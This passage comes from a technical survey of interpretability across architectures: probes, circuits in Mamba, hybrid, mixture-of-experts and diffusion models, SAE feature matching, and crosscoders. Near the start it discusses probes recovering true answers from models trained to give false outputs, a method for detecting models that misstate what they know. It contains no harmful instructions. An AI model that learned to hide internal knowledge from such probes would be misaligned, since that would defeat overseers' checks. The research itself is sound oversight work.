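| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Contrast-consistent search (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Contrastive clustering (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Two of these figures differ from the paper's summary. The summary gives 0.52 for BTLM's contrast-pair probe, but the task-by-task results average 0.71, which reduces Mamba's lead on contrast pairs from 0.24 to 0.05. The summary also gives 0.82 for Mamba's anomaly detector with discriminant analysis, but the task-by-task results average 0.79.

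The averages also mix tasks where the probe had something to recover with tasks where it didn't. On hard capital-city questions with "Bob", Mamba's own output scored 0.91, apparently on the same scale, so the false training had not worked there. Addition is a better test because the models' own outputs scored low, at 0.31 for Mamba and 0.36 for BTLM. The difference-in-means probes scored 0.73 and 0.77. On modular addition and squaring, the probes were close to chance in both models. Sentiment gave the highest scores, up to 0.98, but sentiment is often clear from individual words, which remain distinguishable even in a random network.

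All three methods passed their own tests on recurrent models, with results similar to those for transformers, but this doesn't show that the models compute their answers the same way. A probe that finds the correct sum in Mamba and in BTLM shows that both residual streams contain it in a linearly readable form, but not how either model computed it. Paulo and colleagues note that they didn't try circuit methods. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) argues from closely matching SAE features that circuit analysis should transfer to Mamba, but matching features don't show how information moves between tokens.

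### The indirect-object task in Mamba

Circuit analysis is a harder test because the usual units, attention heads, don't exist in Mamba. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a 370-million-parameter Mamba model with 48 layers. They used prompts with three names because they found the two-name version too simple to be informative. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to the office, Lauren and Isaac give a necklace to someone, and the model should continue with "Lucas". The model completed about 96 per cent of the prompts correctly.

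A Mamba layer has two ways to move information between tokens. A convolution first mixes each position with the few positions before it. The state-space model then runs many recurrences in parallel, each of the form

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t \odot h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $h_t$ is the state (not the residual stream), and $y_t$ is the output. $\bar{A}_t$ controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, $\bar{B}_t$ controls what it writes to the state, and $C_t$ controls what it reads out. All three depend on the current input, while $D$ passes the input directly to the output. $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso therefore used whole layers, the convolution's weights for each relative position, and the state at each token as their units of analysis.

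To find where information travels between tokens, the researchers fed every layer's convolution with activations from a corrupted prompt at every position. The state-space model comes after the convolution, so it also received only corrupted information. They then restored one layer at a time, always the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 0.9. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set of restored layers, and layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 0 also looked crucial when they removed whole layers, but it was absent from 82 per cent of the sets, so its main role here is probably to process each token separately.

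The procedure removes only information that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, so transfers common to both remain. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso therefore call the procedure a proxy.

Inside layer 39, they corrupted the convolution one relative position at a time. The weights that mattered read the previous token at the position just after a name. The layer therefore shifts each name one position forward before writing it into the state, though they couldn't explain why. They then averaged the inputs to the state-space model for each name and sentence position. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the new name score higher than the old one more than 95 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the layer represents names roughly linearly, though the test didn't require the new name to score higher than every other token.

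The averages were interchangeable among the first three name positions but much less so with the fourth and fifth, where names are repeated. Some earlier layer must therefore mark repeated names, but the study didn't identify the mechanism.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also adapted edge attribution patching to keep tokens separate, instead of adding up an edge's effect over all tokens as the standard version does. Their version found a circuit with 85.2 per cent accuracy. Removing every connection out of layer 39 except those at the final token lowered accuracy only to 83.8 per cent, so the layer evidently passes the information the task needs to the final token, where the model produces its answer.

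The tools worked on Mamba, since they found a sparse circuit that still did the task and a place where an edit changed the answer predictably. But this doesn't establish that Mamba has the same circuit as GPT-2. Layer 39 brings names to the final token, as GPT-2's name-mover heads do. GPT-2 also has S-inhibition heads, which stop it from repeating the subject, and the corresponding step in Mamba is among those still unexplained. A whole layer is also much coarser than a head and could contain several mechanisms.

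### Hybrid models

Hybrid models combine attention with recurrent layers, so researchers can remove each part in turn to see what it contributes. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) tested whether retrieval depends on attention alone. Zeroing the attention heads' outputs eliminated retrieval, and the recurrent layers didn't compensate. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) ablated each part of Qwen3.5, a hybrid from Alibaba, and found that attention contributed more to answering questions from the context, while recurrence contributed more to ordinary text prediction.

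Removal can put a model in a state it would never otherwise reach, so later experiments swap activations instead. Standard patching is awkward in recurrent layers, because they merge all earlier tokens into one state with no separate entry for each. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, swapped whole memories, pairing the attention layers' cache, which has an entry for each token, with the recurrent state from another context. In Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1, the answer matched the context that supplied the cache, while its language matched the context that supplied the recurrent state. Retrieval fell to zero with only the recurrent state. With only the cache, it kept 64 to 98 per cent of its full accuracy, but the model answered in the right language 1 per cent of the time.

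Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, traced the process layer by layer in twelve models, some hybrid and some ordinary transformers. In their example, a ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden, and the question is where the ball is. The model must first work out "Alice", which they call the key, and then use it to find "garden". They copied the residual stream at the final token from one story, the donor, into another in which Alice was somewhere else. If the copied activation holds the finished answer, the model should give Alice's place in the donor story. If it holds the key, the model should look Alice up again and give her place in the new story. Their score for the key is

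$$\kappa = \Delta\ell(\text{garden}) - \Delta\ell(\text{hall}),$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the change in the model's score for a word, "garden" is Alice's place in the new story, and "hall" is a place that no explanation predicts. Subtracting "hall" removes changes that affect every place equally.

In every model, $\kappa$ peaked just before a layer containing attention. Across that layer, $\kappa$ fell and the score for the donor's answer rose. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95 per cent of that rise, although only four of its 52 layers have attention. The recurrent layers mainly carried the key to the attention layers.

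Several recurrent layers follow the last attention layer, and they have no attention heads to patch. Kale and colleagues replaced these layers' memories with memories from a prompt in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of Alice's new place against her old one by 2.7, compared with 1.06 when the researchers swapped two places irrelevant to the question. Four of the seven hybrids they tested showed the effect. The type of architecture doesn't determine whether a model shows it, because Nano-9B-v2 did but Nano-12B-v2, the model NVIDIA made it from, didn't.

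This is compatible with the finding that retrieval through recurrence falls to zero, because the two experiments measure different things. Kale and colleagues found a change in the odds that usually left the top answer the same, because attention had already put it well ahead. They also used different models and short artificial stories, and the effect disappeared in Nemotron-H when numbers replaced the places. Recurrent memory can therefore contribute to retrieval in some hybrids even though it cannot do the task alone.

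### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses different subnetworks, or experts, for different tokens, so there isn't one fixed set of neurons to analyse. Patching is also subject to the rerouting problem that Barez and colleagues describe. One response is to explain the experts themselves. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) generated a description of every expert in 14 layers across three models. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on F1, which combines the share of predicted activations that are real with the share of real activations that the description predicts. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 per cent of its experts at a time, had the highest average.

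*RouterInterp* (2026) applies the detection test from automated interpretability to the router. A language model reads a description of an expert and predicts whether the router will choose that expert for new examples. In a small check, people agreed with the language model about as often as they agreed with one another. The baselines include descriptions based on each expert's most frequent tokens and token pairs. These baselines matter because a router with random weights could also send the same word to the same expert.

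F1 scores need careful comparison when models use different numbers of experts. A judge that always outputs "yes" scores 0.67 if half the test examples activate the expert, but only 0.11 if 6 per cent do. Descriptions also don't solve the patching problem. An experimenter could hold the later routers' selections fixed during a patch to isolate its direct effect, but the model would then run with a combination of activations and experts that might never otherwise occur.

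*Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) changes the model instead. It gives each expert an anchor vector, and the router compares the token's activation with these anchors. In one example, "film" goes mainly to an expert for words about films. The similarity scores show why the router chose that expert, but not what the expert then computes. The method doesn't help with models that already use an ordinary router.

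### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with masked positions and fills them in over many steps, and it can use text on both sides of a gap. Researchers therefore have no single next token to score and no single pass in which to intervene. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapted SAEs to two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and compared them with the ordinary language models Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

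Masked positions and visible words may produce quite different activations, so they trained one set of SAEs on masked positions and another on unmasked ones. To test an SAE, they substituted its reconstructions for the model's activations and measured the change in prediction error on all the masked tokens.

In Dream's early layers, inserting some very sparse SAEs reduced the model's error, an effect that was absent or much weaker in the ordinary models. Loss recovery would then exceed 1 even though the SAE didn't reproduce the activations perfectly. A higher score would no longer mean a more faithful reconstruction, so loss recovery couldn't be used to rank these SAEs against those for Qwen.

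To steer outputs, Wang, Jiang and colleagues added a feature's direction at each of 30 denoising steps, either at all positions or only at those still masked. Their score combines how strongly the intended concept appears with the change in fluency. Dream's best score was 0.38, at layer 27, and Qwen's was 0.15, at layer 23. At layer 14, Qwen scored slightly higher than Dream, 0.14 to 0.11.

The comparison between Dream and Qwen matched text length and the range of steering strengths, but not the total intervention. Dream received the vector repeatedly at all positions, while Qwen generated its text in a single left-to-right pass. Dream's higher score may come from this repeated steering rather than from better features. The result shows that SAE steering can work in a diffusion model, but a fair comparison of the features would also have to match how much the steering changes the activations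 over the whole process.

Diffusion models, unlike ordinary ones, can also fill gaps in different orders. On 800 school mathematics problems, Dream got 8 per cent right when it filled the gaps in random order, and 56 and 59 per cent with two orders that started where it was most confident. With the two better orders, the SAE features at masked positions changed more at first and then settled, while features in deep layers kept changing even after the model had chosen the word. Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that such patterns could help design better orders. With only three orders to compare, the changes in features could just as well be a by-product of the order as a reason for its success.

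## Matching features between a Transformer and Mamba

Steering, probes and circuit methods could all work on Mamba even if its features were nothing like a transformer's, so researchers have to compare the features directly to find out whether the two kinds of model learn the same ones. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) compares the features of Mamba-130M with those of a transformer, Pythia-160M.

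The two models are well suited to the comparison because both were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, so each position in a text holds the same token for both, and both have a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12. Wang, Ge and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer, which gave about 295,000 features for Pythia and 590,000 for Mamba. They then ran both models on the same million tokens from the SlimPajama text collection and recorded how strongly each feature activated on each token.

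### Matching features by when they fire

For each Pythia feature $i$, they computed its correlation with every Mamba feature $j$ in every layer and kept the highest value:

$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i-\mu_i)(v_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}.$$

Here $v_i$ lists the strengths of feature $i$ over the million tokens, $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are their mean and standard deviation, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over tokens. This is the maximum pairwise Pearson correlation. It equals 1 when the two features rise and fall together exactly, even if one is always twice as strong as the other. It also ignores the features' directions, which is useful because the coordinates of two separately trained residual streams may be unrelated.

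The highest of 590,000 correlations will be above zero even if no features match. To measure this bias, Wang, Ge and colleagues matched Pythia's features against random SAEs with the same number of features and the same sparsity as Mamba's. From 16 repetitions, they estimated that the average highest correlation would exceed 0.196 by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. With Mamba's actual features, the average was 0.68. More than 55 per cent of Pythia's features had a match above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95.

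Single neurons matched much less well. Pythia's perceptron neurons and their nearest equivalents in Mamba had an average similarity of 0.29, compared with 0.08 for a random baseline. In the first version of the paper, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) described the neurons as showing almost no similarity, which was too strong because 0.29 is well above chance.

The random SAEs show that sparsity and a large dictionary can't explain the result, but the text might explain part of it. Given the same text, an untrained Pythia and an untrained Mamba might share many single-token features like those Heap and colleagues found in random transformers. Wang, Ge and colleagues didn't match features between untrained models, so we don't know how much of the 0.68 depends on what the models learned.

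### How high the score could go

Even two SAEs trained on the same model don't match perfectly, so 1 isn't a realistic ceiling. Wang, Ge and colleagues therefore matched Pythia's features against two other sets. One came from SAEs retrained on the same Pythia model with a new seed. The other came from a second Pythia model, trained with a different seed and data order. They repeated the whole comparison under several conditions:

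| Setting | Same Pythia, new SAEs | Second Pythia | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (SlimPajama) | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 |
| OpenWebText (used in the first version) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.745 |
| SAEs with twice as many features | 0.795 | 0.733 | 0.701 |
| Top-k SAEs | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 |

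In the main experiment, the largest drop, from 1 to 0.806, happens with the model unchanged. Training Pythia again lowers the score by another 0.08, and switching to Mamba lowers it by a further 0.04. On OpenWebText, the last two drops are 0.05 and 0.02.

The comparison with Mamba changes the depth, the parameter count and the training run as well as the architecture. Any of these could contribute to the 0.02 difference, which Wang, Ge and colleagues treat as an estimate of the effect of architecture. Each setting has only one second Pythia run, so we can't tell how much the score varies from one Pythia run to another. If a third run scored 0.74 on OpenWebText, the apparent effect of architecture would vanish. The other Pythia seeds would make this fairly easy to check.

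The search also favours Mamba because its 24 SAEs provide twice as many candidates as the second Pythia's 12, and the best match tends to score higher when there are more candidates. The gap might be wider if both models had the same number of candidates.

The 0.05 also doesn't isolate the effect of the model's seed, because a second Pythia needs its own SAEs. Subtracting the score for retrained SAEs removes their randomness only if SAE training is equally unstable on both models. Features that match almost perfectly in every comparison also shrink both average differences. If half the features lost nothing and the average fell by 0.02, the other half would have lost 0.04 on average.

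Still, Mamba comes slightly below the second Pythia in every row, by between 0.02 and 0.06, so the direction of the gap is fairly reliable. Its size relative to the effect of retraining isn't. On code and in the larger models, switching to Mamba costs more than switching to the second Pythia does. (For the larger models, the second Pythia is an earlier release.)

The average also doesn't show how the loss is distributed across features. For each feature, Wang, Ge and colleagues subtracted its score against the second Pythia from its score against Mamba. More than 60 per cent of the differences were within 0.05 of zero, and 90 per cent lay between −0.23 and 0.07. Most features therefore matched about equally well in both models, while a minority matched much worse in Mamba. Comparing against a third Pythia would show how many features drop by 0.2 just because the model was trained again.

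### Why complex features match less well

Suppose a text has five tokens. A Pythia feature has strengths (0, 0, 0, 1, 3) and a Mamba feature has strengths (0, 0, 0, 3, 1). They fire on the same two tokens and disagree only about which deserves more. Both have a mean of 0.8, so the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{3(-0.8)^2 + 2(0.2)(2.2)}{3(-0.8)^2 + 0.2^2 + 2.2^2} = \frac{2.8}{6.8} \approx 0.41.$$

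In a long text where such tokens are rare, the extra zeros would raise this to about 0.6, but no further.

Features for single tokens mostly avoid this problem. A feature for an opening bracket may fire with about the same strength every time, and activations of (0, 0, 0, 2, 2) in one model correlate perfectly with (0, 0, 0, 5, 5) in the other. A feature for a broad theme fires on many different words, and its activations can rank those words differently in the two models even when the theme is the same. Among the pairs that Wang, Ge and colleagues sampled, two features for the phrase "more or less" correlated at 0.83. In a pair that correlated at 0.36, the Pythia feature fired on particular kinds of intellectual works, and the Mamba feature fired on long words related to books, videos and events.

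A middling correlation therefore doesn't show whether two features fire on only some of the same tokens or on all the same tokens with different strengths. Two rare on/off features that each fire on 100 tokens and share 60 of them also correlate at about 0.6.

To test the effect of complexity more widely, Wang, Ge and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each feature's complexity from its ten strongest examples. Single-token features got the lowest grade, and features with a coherent theme across varied contexts got the highest. More complex features matched less well in both Mamba and the second Pythia. Features with a score below about 0.2 mostly had no recognisable pattern. The grades are rough, though, and accounted for only 29 per cent of the variance in human grades of 64 features.

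Complexity should lower both scores, so subtracting the score against the second Pythia is meant to cancel its effect. That is reasonable for averages, but the difference for any one feature depends on two noisy maxima. Wang, Ge and colleagues couldn't identify any individual feature as belonging to only one architecture, because a low score could mean that Mamba lacked the feature or had it with a different emphasis. They suspect that crosscoders can also fail to distinguish these two cases.

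### Depth, direction and RWKV

A feature in layer $\ell$ of Pythia usually had its best match near layer $2\ell$ of Mamba, which is the same relative depth. The main exception was Pythia's last layer. The pattern supports the matches because the search covered all layers equally and so did not favour it. In Trott's terms, the features correspond in relative position, as induction heads tend to.

Correlation matching isn't symmetric. When Wang, Ge and colleagues started from Mamba's features and looked for matches in Pythia, the average correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.74. That is higher than the 0.72 and 0.71 they found between two Pythia models, but it doesn't mean that Mamba is more similar to Pythia than the two Pythia models are to each other. Mamba devotes a larger share of its layers to simple features, which match well, and its first five layers mostly match Pythia's first two. The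 right upper bound for this direction would come from comparing two Mamba models, but the study includes only one.

The repeat with RWKV-169M shows a larger asymmetry:

| Features from | Matched in | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | RWKV | 0.61 |
| RWKV | Pythia | 0.49 |
| Mamba | RWKV | 0.71 |
| RWKV | Mamba | 0.55 |

Many of RWKV's features thus have no close match in either of the other models. These features could be peculiar to RWKV, or its SAEs could be worse. Wang, Ge and colleagues mention SAE training as a possible cause and don't conclude that RWKV is less like a transformer than Mamba is. Retraining the SAEs on the same RWKV model would help settle this. If the old and new SAEs' features also matched each other poorly, the SAEs would be more likely to be the problem.

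### The induction circuit in Mamba

Two models can share features but compute with them differently, so Wang, Ge and colleagues also studied induction in Mamba-130M. Induction means predicting B after a sequence such as A B … A. Transformers do this with a previous-token head and an induction head.

The researchers used path patching, a form of activation patching in which the change can reach the output only along chosen routes. They measured how much each replacement lowered the model's score for B. The two As were 8 to 128 tokens apart, with 128 randomly generated examples for each condition. They worked backwards from the answer:

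1. They replaced each layer's state just before the second A with the state from a prompt that had a different B. Layer 17 had by far the largest effect, lowering the score by 8 to 10.
2. They replaced the inputs to layer 17's state one position at a time. Only the token after B mattered, and replacing its input lowered the score by 9 to 17.
3. Mamba's convolution builds that input from the current token and the three before it. Corrupting what it received from B lowered the score by 9 to 15, and corrupting what it received from A lowered it by 8 to 11.

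The convolution therefore combines A and B, layer 17 stores the combination in its state, and the model retrieves B when A appears again. Together, the convolution and the state perform the same function as the two attention heads. This fits Trott's functional criterion, and arguably the relational one too, since both circuits first join neighbouring tokens and then look up the result.

Wang, Ge and colleagues call this the same algorithm but acknowledge that the comparison is qualitative. It also comes from one small model. Their measurements suggest that the circuit may vary with the distance between the As. Layer 20 had the second-largest effect at short distances, but when the As were 64 or 128 tokens apart, layer 12 had a larger effect, lowering the score by about 2.

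Mamba differs from the transformer in one detail. It stores the combination one token late, at the position after B, even though the convolution has access to both A and B at B's position. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same delay for names in a larger Mamba, and Wang, Ge and colleagues saw it on the indirect-object task in Mamba-130M. Neither group could explain the delay, which has now appeared in two models and on two tasks.

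The delay matters for anyone who adapts a transformer experiment to Mamba. Replacing the input to layer 17's state at B's position barely changed the score. A researcher who tested only that position would wrongly conclude that the layer did not use B.

### Moving an SAE to another seed

A later study, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), appears to undermine the idea that separately trained models share features, even when their architecture is the same. McCann trained separate SAEs on different seeds of a small transformer that processes bracket sequences, and on nine seeds of Pythia-70M. McCann then matched features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, counting anything above 0.5 as a match. At least 98 per cent of features matched in the later layers of the bracket model, and at least 99 per cent in the middle layers of Pythia, where the average best similarity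 was 0.91 to 0.93.

But when McCann applied one Pythia model's SAE to the activations of another, its explained variance was negative in most layers. The reconstruction was worse than simply predicting the average activation. McCann then looked for a rotation $R$ that would bring the two models' activations together:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I}\lVert A_N O - A_1\rVert_F,$$

where the rows of $A_1$ and $A_N$ are the two models' activations on the same tokens, with their averages subtracted, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the summed squared entries. After the rotation, the moved SAE explained 85 to 99 per cent of the variance. The two models evidently hold much of the same information in different coordinates.

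This doesn't affect correlation-based matching. Suppose a second model's activations are $h' = Qh$, where $Q$ is a rotation. An SAE trained on $h'$ can use the encoder $W_{\mathrm{in}}Q^\top$, and then

$$W_{\mathrm{in}}Q^\top h' = W_{\mathrm{in}}Q^\top Qh = W_{\mathrm{in}}h.$$

Wang, Ge and colleagues trained separate SAEs for each model, so a rotation between the models wouldn't lower their scores. If the second model's activations were a rotated copy of the first's, its features would have exactly the same strengths as the first model's, and every correlation would be 1.

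The high cosine similarities are harder to explain. McCann describes no alignment step in the matching, so the similarities appear to have been computed in each model's original coordinates. If those coordinates differed by a random rotation, the decoder directions should be unrelated. In Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions, the best match among several thousand unrelated directions would have a similarity of about 0.16, not 0.91. If McCann had aligned the models first, the high values would make sense, but they would no longer conflict with the failed reconstruction.

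One possible explanation is that all the SAEs started from the same random directions and didn't move far during training. Their decoders would then match each other regardless of what the models had learned. This is only a conjecture, but it is plausible because Korznikov and colleagues showed that an SAE can do well on several tests while its decoder stays close to its random starting values. Retraining the SAEs from different starting directions would test it. Until someone does, the 98 per cent figure is poor evidence that the models share features.

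The recovered reconstruction doesn't show that individual features correspond either, because an SAE can also reconstruct noise. In the bracket model, an SAE explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A more direct test is to run one SAE on two Pythia models and correlate each feature's strengths on one with its strengths on the other. The average correlation was at most 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Wang, Ge and colleagues got 0.725 between two Pythia models, but high correlations were easier to get with their procedure, because they trained a new dictionary for the second model and matched each feature with the most similar one from any layer.

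McCann also claims that $R$ is indistinguishable from a uniformly random rotation, and asks readers to scrutinise this claim in a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*. The evidence is that $R$ is almost exactly as far from the identity matrix as a random rotation would be (31.99, against a prediction of 32.00), and that its eigenvalues are distributed like those of a random rotation. These two tests are too weak, because a matrix that moves every coordinate one place along, and the last one to the front, would also pass them. It is exactly 32 from the identity and has evenly spaced eigenvalues. McCann separately shows that $R$ isn't close to a reordering of coordinates, but other orderly rotations could also pass both tests.

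The same failure occurred within a single training run. An SAE moved between an early and a final checkpoint of one Pythia-70M model had an explained variance of −0.86, which rose to 0.73 after a rotation. McCann stresses that this result comes from one layer and one pair of checkpoints. McCann also recommends rotating steering vectors before moving them to another model, but reports steering results only without the rotation.

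Aligning models first can reduce the computation needed to train an SAE. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) fits a more general map, a matrix plus an offset, between models in the same family. Using this map to transfer a small model's SAE to a larger model, then training from there, halves the computation. The paper tested Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2, which are all transformers, so it remains open whether a Pythia SAE could be moved to Mamba this way.

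### How far retrained SAEs agree

Comparing directions is safer when two SAEs are trained on the same model, because the coordinates are then identical. EleutherAI trained two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. It paired their features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. Only 53 per cent of features met both conditions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained with different seeds on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared just 30 per cent of their features.

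These results look much worse than the 0.81 that Wang, Ge and colleagues found for retrained SAEs, but the measures differ. Their average counts partial matches, and it includes cases where several features share a partner or the partner is in another layer. Suppose one SAE has a single feature for commas, while another has separate features for commas in lists and in dates. The general feature will correlate moderately with one of the specific ones, which raises the average, but it may well fail the one-to-one test.

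Larger dictionaries may also agree less, but we can't tell from the drop from 53 to 30 per cent because the models differ too. When Wang, Ge and colleagues doubled the number of features, the score for retrained SAEs fell only from 0.806 to 0.795, while the score against Mamba rose from 0.681 to 0.701. A larger dictionary can therefore make two architectures look more alike even when retrained SAEs match each other slightly less well.

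Because SAEs are this unstable, a search for features that Mamba lacks should start with features that recur across several SAEs and several Pythia seeds, then identify those that Mamba's SAEs consistently fail to match.

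## Finding features that one model has and another lacks

When a Pythia feature has no match in Mamba, Mamba's SAE may have failed to learn a feature that Mamba has. A crosscoder removes the matching step because both models share one dictionary. Each feature $j$ has a single strength, $z_j$, and a vector for each model, $d_j^A$ for model A and $d_j^B$ for model B. If one of these vectors has almost no length, researchers treat the feature as a candidate for one that only the other model has.

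### Reading a difference from the decoder

The usual measure is the relative decoder norm, which compares the two lengths. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, define it as

$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^A\rVert_2}{\lVert d_j^A\rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^B\rVert_2}.$$

A value of 1 means that the feature belongs only to A, 0 means only to B, and 0.5 means that the directions are equally long. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a variant for a base model and its chat version:

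$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert_2 - \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert_2}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\rVert_2, \lVert d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert_2\big)}\right).$$

Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if its score is above 0.9, base-only if it is below 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. The two formulas agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but not in between. A cut-off of 0.9 allows the shorter direction to be up to a ninth as long as the other under the first formula, and up to a fifth as long under the second. Counts of exclusive features from studies that use different formulas therefore need converting before they are compared.

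Both measures also depend on the size of the activations. If A's activations were all twice as large as B's, a feature that mattered equally to both would score 0.67 or 0.75, depending on the measure, instead of 0.5. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale the activations so that their median length is the same in both models. Minder and colleagues found that the chat model's larger activations shifted the whole distribution of scores towards the chat side.

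Training minimises the sum of the two models' reconstruction errors, which favours shared features. Suppose a top-k crosscoder can use 200 features per token. A refusal feature that both models have uses one of the 200 and lowers both errors. A feature that only one model has also uses one of the 200 but lowers only that model's error, so training tends to drop it unless that model depends on it heavily.

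The L1 penalty, $\sum_j z_j(\lVert d_j^A\rVert_2 + \lVert d_j^B\rVert_2)$, is the same whether one feature serves both models or two features with the same strengths serve one model each. An L1 crosscoder can therefore split a shared concept into two features that each look exclusive to one model, without increasing the penalty.

### A base model and its chat version

A model and its fine-tuned version are easier to compare because they share an architecture and tokenizer, and fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than its original training did. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13, halfway through the model. They trained one crosscoder with the L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK, which keeps the largest feature strengths across a whole batch, each with about 100 active features per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 features that appeared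 to be chat-only, substantially more than the BatchTopK one, but most of these were also present in the base model.

Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which this happens. The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $a$ to a model's activation whenever it occurs, and the crosscoder's feature rebuilds a length $c$ of it. That model's share of the loss is $(a-c)^2 + \lambda c$, which is smallest at

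$$c = \max\left(0,\; a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 2$, a concept of length 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model gets lengths of 2 and 0. The feature looks chat-only, although the base model has the concept at a third of the chat model's strength. The base model's share of the concept becomes part of its reconstruction error.

The other problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder reconstructs the concept in the base model but with different features. In the simplest case, a chat-only feature and a base-only feature represent the same concept. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1.

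To detect both problems, they ask how much of a supposedly chat-only feature is in the base model's activations. Their method, latent scaling, finds the multiple of the feature that fits those activations best:

$$\beta_j^{\mathrm{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\lVert \beta\, z_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\mathrm{chat}} - h^{\mathrm{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert_2^2.$$

They compute $\beta_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$ in the same way and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\mathrm{base}}/\beta_j^{\mathrm{chat}}$, which is near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. The ratio would be about a third in the example above. Fitting the feature to the base model's reconstruction error instead of its activations reveals shrinkage, and fitting it to the reconstruction reveals decoupling.

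Minder and colleagues count a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features failed this test, while most of BatchTopK's passed. The cut-offs are a judgement call, but BatchTopK also did better at every other threshold they tried when they compared equal numbers of features. Their remedy is to train with BatchTopK or to filter an L1 crosscoder's features by latent scaling.

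They also tested whether the labels pick out features that affect behaviour. They added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far its predictions were from those of the real chat model. Adding every feature closed 59 per cent of the gap over whole responses and 78 per cent over nine early tokens. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norm, the top half closed 50 per cent of the early gap and the bottom half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half when features were ranked by relative norm, but ranking the same features by latent scaling worked almost as well as BatchTopK.

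The contrast between the two crosscoders is probably somewhat exaggerated. All 3,176 L1 features scored above 0.9. BatchTopK had fewer chat-only features, so its list must include some that the base model partly shares, and a ranking is more likely to work on a list with a wider range of scores.

Any such list of features is also incomplete, because much of the difference between the models is not in the crosscoder's dictionary. Over whole responses, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap between the models than the part it did reconstruct.

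The BatchTopK features that passed were easy to interpret. One activated with a strength of 57 on "When were you scared?", addressed to the model, and 16 on "When are people scared?". Others responded to false statements by the user or to different reasons for refusal. About 40 per cent fired mainly on the template tokens that mark where a user's message ends and the model's begins. Minder and colleagues note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that the model learned in chat training from an old one that is now active in different situations.

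### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Jiralerspong and Bricken used crosscoders to compare models from different developers, pairing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. All four models are transformers, so what they call cross-architecture comparison covers differences in details such as depth, tokenizer and, in GPT-OSS-20B, mixture-of-experts layers. These differences are smaller than those between Pythia and Mamba.

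A crosscoder needs activations from both models for the same piece of text. Pythia and Mamba shared a tokenizer, so correlation matching could pair them token by token, but Llama and Qwen may split a word differently. Jiralerspong and Bricken align them as follows:

1. They compare the next token's text in each model. If it is the same, they pair the two activations.
2. If one model has "1989" and the other has "198", they add the next token to the shorter text until both read "1989".
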